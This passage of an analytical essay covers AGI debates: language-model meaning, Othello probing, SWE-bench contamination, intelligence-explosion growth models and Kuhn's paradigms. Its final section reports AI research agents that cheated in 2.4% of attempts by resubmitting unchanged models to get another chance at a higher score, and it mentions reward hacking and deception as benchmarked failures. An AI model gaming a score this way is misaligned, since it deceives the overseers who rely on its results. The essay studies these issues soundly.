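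Marcus had also collected failures of GPT-2, and said that the system had no idea what it was talking about. The LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* reports that GPT-3 handled the same examples well. In August 2020 Marcus and Davis published 157 further tests of GPT-3. New tests are a fair response, since the old ones may have leaked into the training data. But one model's failure at a task is weak evidence that a whole type of system can't do it, especially when the model's successor gets the answer right a year later.

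Current chatbots do well with both of the 2020 prompts. They give the right sum, and they usually give someone facing a bear with only sticks the advice a park ranger would, such as not to run. But companies no longer train chatbots on text alone. They also use pictures, people's ratings of the answers, and rewards for computer code that works. Bender and Koller said in 2020 that their argument didn't apply to systems with extra information of this kind, and that a system might learn some meaning from it. The performance of chatbots in 2026 therefore can't refute the argument, and we can't use it to determine what those chatbots are unable to do.

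### A board inside a network

Researchers can test the claim about form more directly by training a small network only on form and then looking inside it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

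Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million random games. The training data were only lists of moves, with each square as a meaningless symbol, and the network was given no rules, no board and no information about which squares were next to each other. On games outside the training data, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%. Leaving out those games had removed a quarter of all possible games.

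Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. As the network processes a list of moves, it produces thousands of numbers called activations. The researchers trained probes, which are small separate programs, to work out from these activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got the error down to 1.7%.

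Li and colleagues checked whether the nonlinear probe had worked out the board for itself, using traces of the moves in the activations. They applied the same kind of probe to an untrained network, and the probe's error never fell below 25%. They also edited the trained network's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and then let the network finish its prediction. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board rather than on the real one. So the network was using the information that the probe had found.

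According to the same book, a later study resolved the doubt about nonlinear probes. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network records squares as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This makes sense because legal moves depend on whose turn it is. Linear probes worked well with these labels, and the researchers could change the network's predictions by adding suitable numbers to its activations.

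Later work has mostly strengthened the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on a mix of games played under several sets of rules, and probes could still find the board for each set.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) examines how impressive the probes' accuracy is. A person who knew the moves but ignored the colour changes, which are the hard part, would still get many squares right. The paper therefore measures how much of the gap between that score and a perfect one the probes close. With the "mine or theirs" labels, a linear probe was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap, so the network does keep track of the colour changes.

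Some critics question how far the finding extends. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the orbits of simulated planets. The networks predicted the orbits well, but when adapted to related tasks, they didn't apply Newton's laws and behaved as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for each task. A network that can reconstruct an Othello board, with its 64 squares and exact rules, might not be able to reconstruct the world that people write about.

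### When to blame an assumption

Both sides can accept all of these results by changing an auxiliary assumption, as Duhem's point implies. Urbain Le Verrier did this twice with Newton's theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, he rejected the assumption that all the planets were known and calculated where another one should be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune there in 1846. He later blamed another unseen planet for a similar problem with Mercury, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Both changes were reasonable because Le Verrier said where to look, so observations could show that he was wrong. Adding that the planet was invisible would have been unreasonable because it would have ruled out that test.

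The Othello researchers also changed an assumption. When linear probes failed to find the board in the network, Nanda and colleagues blamed the assumption that the network represented discs by colour, rather than concluding that it didn't represent the board. They predicted that linear probes would succeed with different labels, and the probes did. The change would have been much less convincing if they had tried more and more powerful probes until one worked, because a powerful enough probe could compute the board from any network that preserved the list of moves, including one that had learned nothing.

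Bender and Koller also have a reply to the Othello results. They wrote in 2020 that a system could perhaps learn deep structure from form alone, but that this structure wouldn't be meaning. The board represented in the Othello network could be such structure. The 2026 paper *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* lists the convention that ties each symbol to a square among the experiment's "bridge principles". People supplied that convention, and nothing in the network connects a symbol to a square on a physical board.

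They had said this two years before the experiment, so it isn't an excuse made up afterwards. But it weakens their claim. If a system can learn from text how everything in the world is related to everything else, and lacks only the connection between words and objects, we have little reason left to expect it to fail when A asks about the bear. The claim that it hasn't learned meaning could still be true, but it would rule out as little as Searle's does.

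Some programs learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if such programs became as accurate as programs trained on translated examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then said their argument would imply that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That might be true, but if people say the same about every task that a text-only system masters, no task could prove them wrong. They can avoid this by naming in advance a task that they think requires understanding and that a text-only system will never manage.

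### Why people dispute test scores

A high benchmark score shows ability only if the benchmark works and the system hasn't seen the answers. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found problems with both. The benchmark has 500 real bugs and requests from public software projects. For each one, a model gets the description and the code from before the fix, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests.

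OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports flaws in 59.4% of the 138 audited problems, mostly of two kinds. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

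The audit covered only problems that one of OpenAI's models hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. The 59.4% of these that it found faulty come to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the whole test. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems could account for most of the remaining failures.

Several results suggest that the answers had leaked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI thought almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced that setting. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only a problem's identification number, the model produced details of both the description and the official fix.

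OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the tests are too strict, while others accept incomplete repairs. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Landgrebe and Smith cite the low early score as a sign of how much contamination had raised scores on the older test, though they add that the newer tasks were also harder. The later rise doesn't prove them wrong, since the public tasks could have leaked as well, but it does mean the early score can't show what models are unable to do.

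Contamination is also hard to rule out. Landgrebe and Smith describe a study in which researchers hid one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question. Some commercial models could guess it, which they could hardly have done without having seen the question. But a model that fails to guess the hidden answer may still have seen the question. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in all circumstances.

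Landgrebe and Smith rightly say that a test which overstated an ability can't establish that the ability is present, but doesn't show that it is absent either. They don't claim that broken benchmarks prove them right. Similarly, a school that discovers its pupils saw the exam questions in advance has learned little about what they know.

Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unfamiliar material can be tested. They expect that machines will not cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material", where tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Taken literally, this is false. The Othello network never saw a game with one of the four openings during training, yet it played such games almost without error. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean sequences that are new in some deeper way, but they need to specify how new the sequences must be.

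### Problems that nobody had solved

Researchers can avoid leaked answers by testing models on questions that nobody has answered. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it hadn't released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to TNW, they include a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

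A model can't have copied a solution that didn't exist, but people can be wrong about whether a problem has already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Lean can't detect this kind of mistake, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new. It would be surprising if hundreds of results turned out to have been published already, but mathematicians will need time to find out how many are new, correct and interesting. It would also help to know how many problems the model attempted, since 722 successes out of a thousand attempts would mean something different from 722 out of a million.

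Even if only some of the results hold up, contamination is a poor explanation of them. They would show that a machine can go beyond the solutions in its training data, at least in mathematics. They would not affect Searle's argument, and Marcus could still say that mathematics is a special case. Bender and Koller could say that checked proofs gave the model more than form to learn from.

The results are a bigger problem for Landgrebe and Smith. A new proof is a sequence of tokens that was not in the training material, and it can't be a lucky guess if it runs to many pages and every step is correct. They could reply that the proof only recombines methods mathematicians already knew. But most human proofs do that too, so Landgrebe and Smith would have to say in advance how much a machine must invent before they count it as coping with something new.

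## How far to trust untested abstractions about an intelligence explosion

A machine that can do original mathematics might also do original AI research, and could then help build its successor. The intelligence explosion hypothesis is that AI systems that improve AI research would produce ever faster improvement. The two camps at the 2025 workshop agreed about most of the near future but disagreed about this hypothesis. For decades people could argue about it only from general principles, but they now have some data, which has made the argument more precise.

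### Good's argument and its missing premise

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, published the classic version in 1965. In premises:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.

Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

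This much is valid, but Good's further claim that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion doesn't follow. Suppose each machine designs a better one, but the improvements halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every machine would be better than the one before it, but none would be more than about 21% better than the first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that a feedback loop doesn't by itself determine how anything grows.

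Chalmers supplied a premise to fill the gap in 2010. He calls it the proportionality thesis: a more intelligent designer is always better at designing intelligent systems, and by a proportionate amount. His argument is roughly this:

1. People will build a machine more intelligent than any human.
2. If a machine exceeds its designers by some proportion, it can design a successor that exceeds it by at least the same proportion.
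3. Unless something intervenes, machines will go on doing this for many generations.

Therefore, unless something intervenes, there will be a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, the 73rd successor would be about a thousand times as intelligent as the original. The proportionality thesis would be false if the improvements shrank, so Chalmers needs a reason to think they won't. He gives the example of Turing, saying that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, but enough that one could design a computer and the other nothing of importance.

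### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the claims about growth. Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, and Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to hold through a long series of improvements. Thorstad also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. The example is therefore about design skill, which may not increase in proportion to intelligence.

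Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He adds that a single bottleneck can stop an explosion. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, improving all the other steps can make it at most ten times faster. Hardware is also approaching physical limits, since the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide.

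He thinks such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and some versions of it are extraordinary. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad's evidence about computer chips is less one-sided than he suggests. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, but chips kept improving at about the same exponential rate because companies put far more people and money into the work. Falling productivity slows progress if the amount of research stays the same, but in an intelligence explosion every improvement in AI would add to the supply of researchers. Examples of falling productivity can't show whether that supply would grow fast enough to make up for the harder problems.

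Thorstad's last objection is that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Whether "intelligence" has grown linearly or exponentially depends on the unit, and there is no agreed unit. Thorstad invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to propose one. They can also avoid the problem by asking about something that already has a unit, such as the computation needed to train a system of a given ability.

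### How to reason about something unprecedented

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. Much of the debate was about method. Hanson held that people should forecast unfamiliar events with abstractions that have already worked on other data, such as economists' models of growth and innovation. He argued that it is easy to invent a concept that seems to explain a few famous cases. Since nobody can check what such a concept implies about superintelligent machines until those machines exist, he thought we should first test it on things we can observe now.

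This method doesn't always lead to cautious forecasts. Hanson noted that the world economy had doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. He calculated that another change of the same size could shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month. But he expected the whole economy to share in such growth, because innovation usually consists of many small advances that spread between firms. He thought it very unlikely that one project would get far ahead of everyone else.

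Yudkowsky replied that a pattern in past data holds only while its causes stay the same. People with much the same kind of brain produced all the growth in Hanson's data. A machine that redesigned itself would change the thing that does the improving, so past growth rates might be of very little use for predicting what came next. He preferred to reason from deeper causes, even if they gave only rough predictions. He thought self-improvement would probably either fizzle out or explode, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

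Some well-known failed forecasts support him. In 1960, scientists fitted a curve to historical world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The actual figure is a little over 8 billion, because people began to have fewer children. Fisher and Severini describe an older case, in which the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Both forecasts began with real data. But both also predicted explosive growth, so their failure gives little reason to predict another explosion.

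Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, and the history of the first reactor suggests how the two methods can work together. No one had ever produced a self-sustaining reaction for Enrico Fermi to extrapolate from, so he reasoned from causes. A reaction sustains itself if each splitting atom leads, on average, to at least one more. His team built a series of smaller piles that couldn't sustain a reaction, measured how the neutrons multiplied in each, and used the results to predict how large a working pile had to be. In December 1942 a pile of about the predicted size worked. The physicists could test their theory of deeper causes on nearby cases, which is the kind of test Hanson was asking for.

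In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and within days was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought this fitted his view better than Hanson's. Hanson replied that success at one narrow game gives little evidence about how many different tools a general intelligence needs. They hadn't agreed beforehand on what such a result would mean, so it did little to settle their disagreement.

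In written dialogues in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky a question much like Hanson's, mainly about Yudkowsky's theory of how highly capable minds pursue goals. Ngo pointed out that the deepest theories in physics and biology had led to surprising predictions that turned out to be true, and asked which such predictions had come from this theory. He argued that if the theory captured something fundamental, it should have applications that nobody had in mind when it was proposed.

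Yudkowsky's best reply was an analogy with perpetual motion machines. A physicist who understands thermodynamics can reject a design for one without finding the faulty part. Some deep principles are mostly useful for ruling things out, and a theory of very capable minds may predict little about weak ones. Both points are fair, but physicists trust thermodynamics that far because it has passed many tests on engines, chemicals and much else. Without such a record, other people have no good way to tell whether someone who feels sure that a plan must fail is relying on a deep principle or a plausible mistake.

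### A model of growth in software

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from the kind of abstraction that Hanson recommended. Their starting point is a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, versions of which economists have fitted to data on industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, a company can train an equally capable system with half the computation. By one measure, better algorithms reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In the model,

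growth rate of A = c · R<sup>λ</sup> · A<sup>−β</sup>

where R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes growth only about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, growth slows by 29% each time A doubles.

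Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. We can then replace R with A, which gives

growth rate of A = c · A<sup>λ−β</sup>

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if λ/β is greater than 1. If the two are equal, growth is steadily exponential, and if β is greater, growth slows down. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, each takes about 15% more. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year:

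| Exponents | λ/β | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 1.2 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 | 0.75 | 42 months | 20 years |

This settles two points of logic. Feedback isn't enough to produce an explosion, because when β = 0.8, AI systems do all the research on their successors and progress still slows down. Nor do diminishing returns rule one out, since an explosion still occurs when β = 0.5, even though new ideas get harder to find. Good's argument and Thorstad's pond are therefore both inconclusive, and people on either side should want to know the ratio λ/β.

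The model also supports part of what Yudkowsky said in 2008, since steady growth requires an exact balance. But a small departure from that balance can take a long time to matter. With β = 0.5, A would reach infinity after about 15 years if the equation held forever. The first thousandfold improvement would still take half that time, only a few years less than with steady growth.

Fast progress alone isn't evidence of an explosion, because the constant c affects how fast A grows but not whether it accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model that resembles Fermi's calculation. It defines a "reproduction number" for improvements, which is above 1 if each improvement leads to enough further progress to more than offset the increasing difficulty. In the simplest version of the model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress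 without affecting this threshold.

### Estimating the ratio

Past growth rates give a simple estimate of λ/β. If software efficiency (A) has been growing at a steady rate, the boost from increasing research effort (R) must have cancelled out the drag from harder problems, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the ratio exactly 1, right on the boundary. They don't place much weight on this figure, because they had to guess how AI companies divide their spending between staff and computing.

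Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill got higher estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9, for three subfields of AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used this range to work out what would happen if AI did all the research. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, but they add that the estimates are very uncertain and come from limited data.

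The most serious objection is that AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that R is the square root of their product. If labour grows with A but computing power stays fixed, R grows only as fast as the square root of A. Growth would then accelerate only if λ/β were greater than 2, and all the estimates above are lower.

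The limit would be even stricter if labour and computing power couldn't replace each other at all, because a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of computers would spend most of their time waiting for results. But better researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. Companies can also buy more computers as AI earns them more money, although chip factories and data centres take years to build.

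Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could test this by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, then seeing which makes more difference. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### The evidence of 2026

AI systems don't yet do all AI research, but they do a rapidly increasing share of it. Anthropic's figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, show that AI systems wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the company's median researcher spent almost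 nothing a day on AI agents in February and about $600 a day in late August.

These figures show that researchers use AI a great deal, but they don't show how much faster research is going. A company can double its spending on agents without doubling its discoveries, and it can produce more code without producing better code. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes how observers interpret the same facts differently. Some see the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools, comparable to spreadsheets or modern programming languages.

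Cunningham and colleagues try to decide between these views by working out how strong the feedback would have to be. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If λ/β is 1, research effort has to double each time software efficiency doubles. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score, so each extra point has to increase research effort by roughly 15%.

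Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much it has increased. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below 15%. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

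The true figure could easily be lower than 9%. Programming is only one part of research, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, the research organisation where Cunningham works, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% a point.

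But the conclusion could be wrong in the other direction. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent models may have helped much more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, well above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples every year, but they also list an estimate that it grows tenfold. Using the tenfold figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, and a 9% gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

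So the calculation can't show that we are safely below the threshold. Two of the researchers wrote in a note for METR (2026) that it was "very loose" and meant as a first draft, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also say that AI hasn't yet reached the threshold and that newer systems are probably approaching it, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence. Chan and colleagues call an explosion possible and urge governments to prepare for one, without claiming that it will happen. AI Futures Project is more confident. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites its November update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

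METR has also tested whether AI agents can improve software on their own. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already fast version, and they made only small contributions. This is better evidence than a survey, but it comes from one contest, and contestants had already found most of the easy improvements.

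Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest why results like this are hard to extrapolate. They compare an AI agent to a robot that quickly picks all the apples within its reach, then has to stop until somebody builds a taller robot. A burst of discoveries by AI could therefore be the start of an intelligence explosion, or it could end once the agents have solved the problems within their reach.

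### What the equation leaves out

The exponents might not stay constant. If code already runs at half the highest speed a chip allows, no researcher can do more than double its speed. Bottlenecks can have the same effect. Suppose training a system has two necessary stages costing $50 each, and AI can improve only one. Even if that stage became free, the total cost would fall only from $100 to $50. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research much more than others, which they think will probably produce "growth spurts" that don't last.

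Efficiency could also grow without making AI more capable in general. Algorithms are relatively easy to improve automatically because a computer can measure whether a change has worked. AI systems might therefore become extremely good at mathematics and at optimising software while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. Efficiency could then rise very quickly while the systems still couldn't reliably book a flight. Thorstad's complaint that people assume too much about "intelligence" also applies here, because a large increase in one ability doesn't guarantee a large increase in the rest.

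The hardest assumption to test is that research by machines will follow the same pattern as research by people. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power into a single quantity, R, so that they can use historical data about people to predict what AI will do. Yudkowsky's 2008 objection applies to this step, because λ and β describe a period when humans did nearly all the work. Machines might duplicate one another's efforts more than people do, since many would be copies of the same model, or they might coordinate far better. Cunningham and colleagues mention an experiment that could help to find out, in which a company would randomly assign AI agents to teams instead of human researchers, vary the number of agents and their computing power, and measure how much faster the software improves.

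## What it means to call the field pre-paradigmatic

Economists who model AI research can at least say which measurements would improve their estimates. In many other arguments about AGI, people don't agree on what would count as an answer. They often explain this by calling the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it lacks shared problems, methods and standards for judging a solution. The word comes from the work of Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science. Some people also use the label as a premise for arguing that nobody should be confident about anything in a field this immature.

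### Kuhn's account

In 1958 Kuhn began a year at a research centre whose members were mostly social scientists. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he recalls being struck by how much they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers and chemists rarely argued about such questions, though he doubted that natural scientists had better answers to them. He attributed the difference to paradigms shared by natural scientists, which he defined as achievements that everyone in a field recognises and that for a time provide model problems and solutions.

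Before a field has a paradigm, several schools compete. *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of Kuhn's book, gives the example of theories of light before Newton. Some people thought light consisted of particles coming off objects, others that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that the eye sent something out. Each writer had to start from the foundations and could choose which observations to explain. In their books, these writers often responded to rival schools as much as they described nature.

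This period ends when one school solves a problem so impressively that most newcomers join it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such a solution suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and provides a standard for judging the answers. Kuhn called the routine research that follows "normal science". Researchers who no longer have to defend their foundations can take on slower, more specialised work.

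### Electricity before Franklin

In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group thought that attraction was fundamental, and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another thought that attraction and repulsion were equally fundamental. Neither could explain much about conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors, but they had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Experimenters' assumptions even affected what they wrote down. Few early accounts mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the effect didn't seem electrical.

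Several people who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, and in the 1740s at least two of them independently invented the Leyden jar, a glass jar that stores charge. According to Benjamin Franklin's theory, charging the jar adds fluid to the inside and drives an equal amount off the outside, and connecting the two sides lets the fluid rush back. This explanation was the most effective argument for his theory, which became the shared basis for electrical research.

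Franklin's theory didn't explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, since on his account both have too little fluid. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed two electrical fluids instead of one, and electricians disagreed about this for years. But they soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both sides went on using the theory. A field can therefore have a paradigm while a basic question remains open.

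In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn said that a field's early schools have paradigms too. A mature field gains a better kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles and gives clues to their solution. "Pre-paradigmatic" is therefore slightly inaccurate even by Kuhn's later account. It is more useful to ask separately whether a field has one main school, agreed problems, agreed standards, and an achievement that people use as a model.

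### Three fields that get one label

Machine learning engineering does fairly well on all of these. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which researchers train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. The field also has an achievement that people copied. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet photo-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, allowing five guesses per picture, compared with about 26% for the next best team. Within a few years nearly all the contestants were using neural networks.

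The agreement is about how to do the work, and people who share it can still disagree about whether the resulting machines are intelligent. Kuhn describes a similar situation in the early nineteenth century, when chemists all used the rules for combining substances that had come out of John Dalton's atomic theory but disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Agreed standards can also be bad, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

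Theories of intelligence look much more like theories of electricity in 1740. Psychometricians start from people's test results, and ARC Prize from how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. Landgrebe and Smith start from the changing surroundings people have to cope with, and Deutsch from the creation of new ideas. Like the electricians, each group emphasises the facts its theory handles best. Psychometricians do share methods and a century of data, which fits Kuhn's later view that a school can have its own paradigm. But their success in measuring people hasn't persuaded the other groups that the same scale suits machines.

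Language models could become for this field what the Leyden jar was for the study of electricity, a strange device that every theory has to explain. A theory of intelligence might win people over by predicting, before anyone runs the tests, which tasks a new model will fail. So far, no theory has won general acceptance that way.

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. In the early 2020s, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi said that the author's name was usually his best clue to which school a new article belonged to, because the schools had formed around particular researchers and laboratories. In complexity theory, by contrast, a trained reader can recognise a result as, say, a lower bound on how long a problem takes to solve without knowing who wrote it.

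Alignment researchers also lack an agreed test of success. They want to know whether a powerful system will do serious harm once people rely on it, and as Bowkis and colleagues point out, they can't safely find out by trying. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's activations, and reasonable experts can disagree about what the results imply for the powerful system.

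### An alignment problem with an agreed score

Part of alignment may already have moved beyond the pre-paradigmatic stage. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing benchmarks can measure. They include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants). For each one, a team of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to reduce it.

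An agent reads earlier research and its teammates' results, proposes a training method, and applies it to a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 out of 1 and the trained model scores 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of the share closed on each benchmark. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero overall, so an agent has to improve the model on every benchmark. A method also fails if it makes the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

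For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

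This closely resembles normal science. The problem and the score are fixed in advance, and the agents mostly build on published techniques. Nearly all of their methods against sycophancy (98%) trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But that convergence is weak evidence about human researchers, because we would expect copies of one model that had read the same papers to converge.

Even the cheating shows the value of an agreed standard. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score. This is easier to recognise as cheating when a task has written rules and a fixed measure. When experts disagree about what a good answer looks like, a misleading answer can pass as a difference of opinion.

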